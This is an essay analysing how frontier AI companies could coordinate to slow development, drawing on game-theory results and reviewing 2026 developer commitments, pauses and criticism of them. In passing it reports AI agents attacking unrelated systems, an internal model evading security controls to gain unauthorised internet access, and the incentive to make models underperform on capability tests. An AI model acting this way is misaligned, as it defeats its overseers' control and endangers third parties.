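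Developers may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, because US courts generally protect joint petitions to the government even if the law would reduce competition. The protection would not cover a private slowdown while the companies wait for the law to pass.

The developers could submit a draft agreement for the slowdown itself to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. Just Security notes that this often takes months. That is too slow for an emergency but could suit an agreement that the developers prepare in advance. Even a favourable letter would not stop a state or a customer from suing.

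A binding common limit with shared triggers and penalties therefore needs help from a government. A statutory exemption would let companies write their own agreement, but they would still have to make it self-enforcing. A legal duty would make a private promise unnecessary. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Voluntary commitments to a government, such as those in the White House accord, do not create a legal duty. A limit that binds both Chinese and American developers requires action by both governments.

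## Getting rivals to start together

Developers may never start a joint pause, even if the law allows one. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, faced a question about this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026: would he call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it? "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

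Racing by everyone is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, and promising "I will stop if you stop" does not change this. If all five developers make that promise, they keep it whether they all stop or all carry on racing.

### When everyone can see a stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops permanently. (In the same economists' pacing model, firms can slow down and speed up as they like.) A firm that has stopped still earns money from the technology it has built, but less and less as its rival improves. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends only when both firms have stopped.

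If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where two equally advanced firms would each stop if they assumed the other would advance no further. At the upper limit, the proportional gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the hazard. A firm that stops there leaves its rival facing the same choice alone, so it knows the rival will stop too.

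In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and rises as the technology advances. Their formulas give these results:

| Case | Years of full-speed development before the firms stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| The market always splits evenly | 1.0 | 22% |
| The firms compete for shares (lower limit) | 1.9 | 44% |
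| The firms compete for shares (upper limit) | 3.5 | 78% |

In this example, there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the upper limit. So if each firm can see when the other stops, the race is guaranteed to end, but it may end far too late.

The argument also works with more than two firms. In the all-or-nothing version of the five-developer example, suppose developers can stop permanently and publicly. Once four have stopped, the fifth gets 2 by stopping and 0 by racing, so it stops. Each earlier developer can foresee that those after it will stop, so the first can stop safely. With the original payoffs, the fifth would get 4 by racing, so it would race, and the first would not stop.

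The danger also has to end when development does. In an extension of the model, the danger stays at the level set by the most advanced technology ever built, so firms weigh their extra profit only against the danger added by going further. If the danger is the same at every level of technology, going further adds none, and the upper limit disappears.

### When news of a stop arrives late

If its rival learns of a stop only after a delay, the first firm to stop loses ground in the meantime while the danger continues. Suppose that progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*. The hazard is a constant *λ*, greater than *α*, and the discount rate is *r*. Racing until disaster strikes is then an equilibrium if the average delay is at least

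(*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*).

In their main illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set *α* at 0.5, *β* at 0.25, *λ* at 1 and *r* at 0.1. If these are yearly rates, the delay would have to average at least 15 years. It is this long partly because the technology is extremely dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. The delay can be much shorter if developers are more impatient. At a discount rate of 1, which gives next year's profits a weight of 37%, a year and a half is enough.

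When news travels faster, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each still wants the other to stop first. The firm that holds out earns extra profit until it learns that its rival has stopped. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. When detection is fast, the firms' waiting takes them past the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

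### How much trust a stop requires

So far, each firm has known that the other is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. A rational developer may also behave this way if it thinks AI is safe. Trust here means the probability that the rival is not this type.

Two levels of trust matter. One is the level at which firms are willing to stop simultaneously, and the other is the level at which a firm is willing to stop first and hope that its rival follows. In the main illustration, with an average delay of four years, these are 6.9% and 30%, which divides trust into three zones:

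- Below 6.9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 6.9% and 30%, willing firms may stop together at once or race for ever, depending on what each expects.
- Above 30%, willing firms can no longer be certain to race for ever. At 50% trust, the chance that two of them do so is at most 19%.

Faster detection raises one of the two levels and lowers the other. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to firms with 8.3% trust in each other.

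| Average delay before a rival notices a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What two willing firms do at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | Stop together or race for ever |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | Race for ever |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | Race for ever with a chance of at most 90% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% | Race for ever with a chance of at most 38% |

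When firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting, so a simultaneous stop requires more trust. But it also lets a willing rival respond sooner to a firm that stops first, so stopping first requires less trust. At 8.3% trust, cutting the news delay from four years to two makes a simultaneous stop impossible but doesn't yet make stopping first worthwhile. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

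The trust required is low in this example because disaster is so likely that a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. With a hazard of 0.55 instead of 1 and a one-year delay, a firm needs 30% trust to stop first, compared with 11% before. In practice, modest improvements in monitoring may not help developers who distrust one another. Assessors who could confirm a stop within days would be far more useful at the start of an agreement.

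### Promises that wait for each other

Badly worded promises can keep two developers from starting a restraint agreement, even if they trust each other completely and would both rather stop together than race together.

| What the developers promise | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both: "I will stop once you have stopped" | Both wait for ever |
| Both: "I will do whatever you do" | Both stop or both race, and either keeps the promises |
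| One: "I will do whatever you do"; the other: "I will do the opposite" | Nothing they do can keep both promises |
| Both: "I will stop at noon on 1 April if the holder has your identical promise by 1 March" | Both stop on 1 April |

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, trace this kind of failure to promises that depend on what the other side does. They instead make each promise depend on what the other side has promised. In the last row of the table, a third party, perhaps a law firm or the agreement's assessor, holds the promises. If it has both on 1 March, neither developer has to see the other stop before stopping itself. If it has only one, it returns that promise, and neither developer has fallen behind.

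With a common date, neither developer has to move first, but one could still sign and then continue past the noon deadline to see what its rival does. The deposit holder should therefore collect the deposits beforehand and have assessors at both companies on the day.

Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game with a finite number of actions has a set of voluntary conditional commitments whose equilibria cover every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. The folk theorem for repeated games covers the same range of outcomes, but here the players need only a single round. Their example is a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain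 by switching.

The theorem assumes that commitments are binding and can respond to each other, but it doesn't specify which real devices would work this way. It also allows many equilibria, including ones in which nobody cooperates. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the parties are fairly likely to do so if they can talk first. If lawyers forbid developers to discuss terms, each developer could make a sincere promise that matches none of the others.

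Developers may also refuse to reveal how advanced their models are until their rivals do the same. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to this problem. Each player makes its commitments and disclosures conditional on the others', and anyone who breaks the arrangement learns nothing. A holder could make developers' disclosures conditional in this way by collecting sealed reports and releasing them only once it had them all.

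### Promises that read each other

A computer program can check another's commitment by reading it. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. If both submit the rule "cooperate if our programs are identical, otherwise defect", the programs match and both cooperate. A player that submits anything else makes the other program defect and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. The same idea works with more players, because if one deviates, the programs of all the others punish it.

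Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because two programs with the same meaning but slightly different text will defect against each other. Researchers have therefore studied programs that try to prove what the other will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) analyses a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, although each seems to be stuck waiting for the other and most computer science graduate students guess that both will defect.

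The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement. The two programs are designed to cooperate if there is a proof that they cooperate, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists, and both programs find it. Two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof of defection will both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous, because the theorem implies that a proof of defection exists and they find it.

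Some of this has practical limits even for software. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also points out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because always defecting is a best reply to a program that always defects. In its experiments with programs that have only partial information about each other, more transparency allowed more cooperation. Faster detection had a mixed effect in *Racing to Ruin*, perhaps because the programs in these experiments learn about each other before they choose, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

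A company cannot commit itself as a program does, because its managers can change their minds after others have read their plans. The nearest equivalent is a binding contract that takes effect only when the holder has received the same text from every developer. As under Tennenholtz's rule, the texts should be identical. If each developer writes its own version, somebody has to judge whether the versions are equivalent, and a reluctant developer can dispute that judgment.

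### Paying developers to sign

An assurance contract takes effect only if enough people join. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If the mayor promises that work will begin only when everyone has agreed to help, nobody risks wasted effort. But "nobody agrees" remains an equilibrium. If walking to the town hall takes even a little trouble, people who expect the plan to fail will stay at home, which causes it to fail.

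Suppose each of the five developers has to spend 0.5 on lawyers and preparations before it can sign an AI agreement, which takes effect only if all five sign. A developer that signs gains a net 1.5 if the others also sign and loses 0.5 if they don't. It should sign only if it sees more than a 25% chance that all four others will. If those four decide independently and are equally likely to sign, each must be at least 71% likely to do so.

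Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays those who signed if the contract fails. Suppose a sponsor offers each signatory 1 in that case.

| Choice | Payoff if all four others sign | Payoff if any of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign without the sponsor's offer | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sign with the sponsor's offer | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

With the offer, each developer is better off signing whatever the others do, so all five sign and the sponsor pays nothing. The offer only has to cover the cost of signing, which may be small compared with what a developer could earn by racing.

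If the threshold is four signers, one developer will still stay out, but the agreement can no longer fail just because developers expect it to. A developer that expects it to fail will sign to collect the money paid to signers in that case.

The sponsor can lose money if it misjudges the developers. If one of them prefers racing to joint restraint, it will refuse to sign, and the sponsor will owe each of the other four a payment of 1. A developer that expects this refusal may sign only for the payment, so signatures become weaker evidence of support for restraint. Tabarrok's results are less encouraging when people's valuations are private. In one large-group example, a sponsor that sets its terms to maximise profit gets the public good built only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts probably can't raise much money, because it is hard to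 find many people who are sure to value the good above some minimum. Five well-studied companies are a more promising group than a crowd of strangers, though their views on the danger of AI may be just as hard to verify.

Experiments offer some support. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that Cason and Zubrickas found that these contracts increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok, who has since worked with both researchers, writes in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the payments work in laboratory experiments. Nobody has tried these contracts on companies deciding whether to give up a technical lead.

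### A pledge by the researchers

Researchers could also use an assurance contract without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a pledge that takes effect once at least *N* employees at every frontier lab have signed. Each signatory would then stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months. They could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research at work. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

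A website would verify signatories' jobs but keep their names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each lab without naming the lab. The proposal's author was asking for feedback and hoped to survey researchers first, to find values of *N* and *K* they would accept, but had no plans to run the project.

The obstacles are serious. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might also face government scrutiny. The author knew of no way to verify a work email address without some risk of the employer finding out. The survey would probably also need approval from an ethics board.

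The trigger is also hard to meet. If each of the seven labs independently has a 90% chance of reaching *N* signatures, the chance that all seven do is only 48%. Dropping the Chinese labs would make the trigger easier to meet, but the author wondered whether Western researchers would still take part. The pledge also has no start date and no penalty, so once it took effect, each signatory could wait to see whether colleagues left. A date fixed in advance, say 30 days after the last lab reached *N*, and a fund for people who lost their jobs would each remove a reason to wait.

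Even a successful walkout might achieve less each year. In reply to a reader, the author agreed that the period when researchers could have a major effect may be closing. The employees' petition of July 2026 demanded much less of its signatories. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked for government help with tools for pacing AI, not for signatories to stop work, so the number who signed is weak evidence of how many would pledge to stop.

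### Taking the first step alone

If no contract is available, one developer can hold back briefly and hope that the others respond. In the all-or-nothing version of the example, a developer that restrains itself alone for a month loses 3. If this persuades the other four to join from the second month onwards, the first developer then gains 38 at a monthly discount factor of 0.95. Holding back for a month is worthwhile if it raises the chance of lasting joint restraint by more than about 8 percentage points. If the developer had to hold back for six months before the others joined, it would lose about 16 and could gain about 29, so the chance would have to rise by more than about 54 points. A short period of restraint therefore needs a much smaller increase in that chance to be worthwhile, provided that rivals can see it and respond in time.

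If one developer holds back first, whether its rivals follow depends on which game they are in. In an assurance game, the first move reduces their fear of holding back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, it lets them get ahead, unless it leads to an agreement with penalties or they expect to lose the developer's future restraint if they don't follow.

A step also reassures rivals only if a developer that intended to keep racing would not have taken it. OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence of restraint. According to Axios, Altman said a security breach had forced the pause, and a company determined to win might have done the same. Rivals would have learned more if OpenAI had voluntarily stopped profitable work and let outsiders confirm that it had stopped.

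The most drastic first step a developer could take is to shut down. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that this would send a hard-to-ignore message that coordination might be possible, but concedes that it probably would not bring about a joint slowdown. In *Racing to Ruin*, a permanent stop is powerful because it leaves only one rival, with nobody left to race. If one of five developers closed, the other four would still be racing each other. The closed company would also have no further restraint to offer in exchange for theirs.

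A developer could keep that bargaining power by taking a smaller step. It could stop large training runs for a month, invite assessors to confirm the pause, and announce that it will continue for another month if two named rivals do the same by a given date. If they don't, it resumes training, having lost a month but learned something about its rivals.

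## Judging the commitments made so far

Developers are more likely to follow another developer's first step if they have already promised to. Leading developers have made many public statements about slowing down, but most of them promise very little. In the table, an agreement commits several developers to one another. In an offer, a developer says what it would do if others acted, and in a preference, it says only what it would like. A unilateral step or promise requires nothing from rivals.

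| Statement and its kind | Who is bound | Participation threshold | Trigger | Monitoring | Response to a breach | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a pause, 2023 (appeal) | Nobody | All key developers | None, since it was to start at once | Required, but no method given | Governments step in | After at least six months |
| Anthropic's original pause commitment (unilateral promise) | Anthropic | None | A model nears a dangerous level without adequate safeguards | Mostly the company's own tests | None | Adequate safeguards |
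| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 (escape clause) | OpenAI, until it invokes the clause | One careless rival can release it | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's own judgment | None | None |
| Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, January 2026 (preference) | Nobody | Every competitor | None | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 (offer) | Anthropic, loosely | Other developers at or near the frontier | Not specified | Systems that do not exist yet | Not specified | Not specified |
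| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 (preference) | Nobody | None | None | Tools still to be developed | None | None |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 (unilateral steps) | OpenAI | None | Security incidents | The company itself | None | After about two weeks each |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026, first step (unilateral promise) | Anthropic | None | None, since it applies at all times | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators may report it | None |
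| The same plan, later steps (proposal) | Nobody yet | Companies in democracies, then governments | Not specified | Embedded evaluators | Not specified | Not specified |
| White House Accord, September 2026 (agreement) | Six companies, without legal force | None, since all six signed together | Training or deploying a frontier model | Internal teams, outside auditors and boards | Fix the problem | None |
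| Anthropic's delay and waiting period, November 2026 (unilateral steps) | Anthropic | None | Each new frontier model | Embedded evaluators | None | January for the delay, if safety work has gone well |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 (proposal) | Nobody yet | Frontier labs | Successive capability thresholds | Not specified | Not specified | Limits loosen as safeguards improve |

The only agreement in the table does not limit anyone's pace, and every developer that has actually slowed down did so alone.

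The Future of Life Institute's unanswered 2023 call for a pause was more specific than most of what followed. The Institute asked developers not to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and set a minimum length for the pause. It wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all key actors, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. These clear terms did not lead to a pause, because no developer had offered to accept them and nobody had a way to check compliance.

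### The only agreement

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They committed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
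2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does well on participation, since it covers most of the leading American developers and they all signed together, so none had to go first. It does badly on almost everything else a restraint agreement needs. A company can have excellent controls and still develop as fast as its chips allow, which is why Gan expected no slowdown from the accord. The auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals have no right to see the findings and could not base their own restraint on them. The accord also sets no penalty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

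The accord's most useful provision for a future restraint agreement may be the promise to meet regularly to set standards, since the companies could use those meetings to agree on common tests. The signatories also accepted that the measures might eventually become law. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presents it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

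### What developers have offered one another

At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei answered a hypothetical question that assumed every competitor had already agreed to pause. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely say yes to that question and still intend to race, since it would gain more by racing alone. If the two executives meant what they said, their answers rule out only deadlock, the game in which a developer would rather have everyone race than have everyone pause.

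The June statement went further. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if two conditions were met. First, there must be systems that let developers verify one another's restraint and prevent anyone from secretly using a slowdown to get ahead. Second, other developers at or near the frontier must also slow down in a way that can be verified. Anthropic added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

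A rival could not accept this offer as it stands. If OpenAI and Google stopped training tomorrow, they would not know whether they had satisfied Anthropic, because it named no limit, no assessor and no required set of companies. "We expect" is also a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour, which the company could revise without breaking a promise. The requirement for several countries probably gives Chinese developers a veto.

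Anthropic acknowledged some of these gaps, saying that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever carried on during a pause could take the lead. It promised research on the missing systems and talks with other companies. But it did not respond when a magazine asked how such a brake would work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the call was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the company was right to warn but understated both the risks and the barriers to control.

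OpenAI did not take up the offer. In a report that week, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said that decisions about pace should not be left "to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The June offer lacked such tools. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who could have put their own staff to work on them. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

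The statement binds nobody, but it may still have been useful. Schulman signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge helps much more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally," which fits either game.

### From the September plan to the November proposals

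Amodei's September essay turned the general wish to slow down into a sequence of steps. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

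Only the second and third steps could slow everyone down, and the plan leaves their terms open. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed it, but each could support the general idea without agreeing on a limit. The first step is the best test of an endorsement so far. Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI too, and the company has since given evaluators real but considerably narrower access. A rival's public example therefore changed OpenAI's behaviour, though by less than Altman had promised.

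On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers accept evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. The education researcher Stephen Downes thinks it amounts to no limits at all (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*).

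That is a little harsh, because the proposal does name a possible measure: perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. A shared scale would help developers define a trigger, but perplexity has two weaknesses as a limit. Later training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its text prediction, so developers could move their effort there. A developer that wanted to stay under the limit would also have a reason to make its model look worse, and training a model to predict badly on a test is much easier than training it to predict well. An assessor would need access to the model before anyone could alter it for the test.

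Amodei's November essay, published the same day, makes Anthropic's June offer harder to interpret. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas in June the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others did. One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, would be much weaker if Chinese developers verifiably stopped as well, but his other reasons, the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely, would still apply. Anthropic's willingness to slow down seems firmer than ever, but rivals can no longer be sure that it would join a full pause. Anthropic could easily confirm the June offer if it still stands in full.

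### Promises with a way out

Anthropic's original pause commitment had a clearer trigger than any of the later statements. It required no cooperation from rivals and stayed in force until the company rewrote it in February 2026. Detecting violations would not have been enough to enforce it, because Anthropic could change the commitment on its own. A deposit or a contract with other developers would have made changing it expensive.

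The company explains that the total risk depends on what every developer does, which is a reasonable argument for a conditional promise. But Anthropic dropped the old commitment about four months before it published the June offer, and that offer cannot take effect until someone builds a verification system. In the meantime, Anthropic had no firm commitment to pause of either kind. Amodei writes in his November essay that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This again makes stopping depend on danger, but with no test and no judge outside the company.

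Some developers wrote exceptions into their commitments. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

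Such a clause resembles the threat that enforces a restraint agreement, since a developer that lowers its standards can expect others to lower theirs. But a company that never promised anything can trigger the clause, and that company may not care how its rivals respond. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. If all five developers in the example had a clause like this, one careless release could lead the other four to loosen their safeguards, and no clause would require them to restore those safeguards later. An agreement could keep the threat but limit the damage by letting members loosen their safeguards only as far as the careless developer had, and only until that developer returned to the common standard.

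### Restraint that did not depend on rivals

OpenAI's pauses in August and September were unrelated to other companies' promises. The August pause lasted two weeks. The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that this pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI has since run frontier training without live internet access.

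OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". There is no reason to doubt that, but this pause, like the one in August, is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave in a joint slowdown. The pauses are better evidence of what triggers a developer to stop. They show that it will do so after a serious incident of its own without a guarantee from anyone else, but not that it would stop after a rival's incident, as a joint agreement would require.

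Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of the model weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with safety progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees have moved from work that advances the frontier to safety projects.

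The size of the sacrifice is harder to judge. The delay covers only pretraining, not all of the company's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. Anthropic can keep improving its existing models. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain the world an extra year or two, but this delay lasts six weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so each week of delay now holds back about as much progress as two weeks would have then. By that measure, Anthropic gives up more progress than the delay's length suggests, but the delay also does less to offset the acceleration.

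Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons. If investors tolerate short delays, other listed developers will find it harder to cite shareholder pressure as a reason not to match them.

Anthropic's other new measure is an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

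At present the 14-day wait can hardly slow Anthropic down. If a new generation of models takes six months, the wait adds at most about 8%, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The rule would matter much more if AI shortened the cycle. A generation that took two weeks to build would take up to four with the wait, and even if building took no time at all, the company could complete only about 26 generations a year. The wait would therefore limit a runaway acceleration, provided Anthropic kept to it. The temptation to drop the rule would be greatest at that point, when each fortnight would be very valuable, and rivals have not promised to wait too.

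### The critics and the replies

Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The challenge has merit because no law prevents a company from slowing its own development, and an executive who says the danger is urgent should be able to point to something the company has given up. But refusing to slow down unilaterally does not prove that an executive is insincere, because each company in the five-developer example loses if it goes first, even though it would gain if all five slowed down. Companies that tried to slow down together would face the dispute over an antitrust exemption.

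The challenge is much fairer when it concerns short first steps, which require little sacrifice. Anthropic's delay partly meets that version of the challenge, and would have met it more fully if the company had said what its rivals could do to get it to delay longer.

OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind. This is right, but it would be more persuasive if the company also said which limit it would accept.

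Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a deeper objection. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks the industry should not design or run its own supervision. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public as Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf takes this as a sign that safety comes second to commercial ambition. (The company went ahead in November and raised $81 billion. Altman, by contrast, said in September that OpenAI would delay its own public offering until it could make confident decisions about safety, while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.)

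Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government requires those banks to have supervisors. Karpf argues that evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fraction of what its staff earn, and will depend on funders with a stake in the company if they earn as much. Karpf expects their relationship with Anthropic to resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, whose accounts it audited before Enron collapsed. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

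METR's record since then is evidence against part of this criticism. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, and it reported that the company was speeding up shortly before Amodei announced a delay. An evaluator that simply served the company would probably have done neither. But Gyges's point about revocation still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access just when the findings began to matter. A restraint agreement could remove much of this weakness by treating withdrawal of access as a breach, so the other members could respond even without knowing what the company was hiding.

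Karpf also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to control. On this view, Anthropic asks the government to require testing and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would burden its competitors more. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long called for well-considered rules even when people accused it of capture, but a company seeking an advantage would also be persistent. It makes more sense to judge each rule separately. Anthropic gives up little by supporting compulsory evaluators, but it would give up a great deal under a law that let the government block its internal training runs, because such a law restricts frontier companies most. Its support for that law is better evidence of good faith, if the law survives negotiations between lobbyists and legislators over the details.

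The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the most direct attack. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November) reported that the group's statement of 18 November calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

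Some signatories are safety researchers and others want AI to advance faster, so the number of signatures does not show how many people think Anthropic should slow down. The charge of inconsistency still deserves an answer. In the November essay, Amodei concedes that being the leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it also gives Anthropic more power to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because these attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

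This could work well for practices that barely slow a company down, and OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators is a plausible example. It is less likely to work for restraint. Some researchers may prefer to join a slower company, but customers will usually prefer a better model, and a rival can attract them by not slowing down too. The Race to the Top therefore gives Anthropic a reason to show that caution is practical, without giving its rivals much reason to match a long delay.

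### Asking for a law

Amodei now agrees with the critics on one central point. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote in November, because "all it takes is the defection of one company". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the legislation that Amodei wants instead:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training or internally deploy a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents.
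2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, possibly through a compulsory waiting period.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for example by blocking models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

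This outline fills more of the table's columns than any earlier statement. It specifies who would be bound, who would check compliance and what would follow a breach, though Amodei leaves the thresholds open. A government would enforce the agreement, so it would not be self-enforcing.

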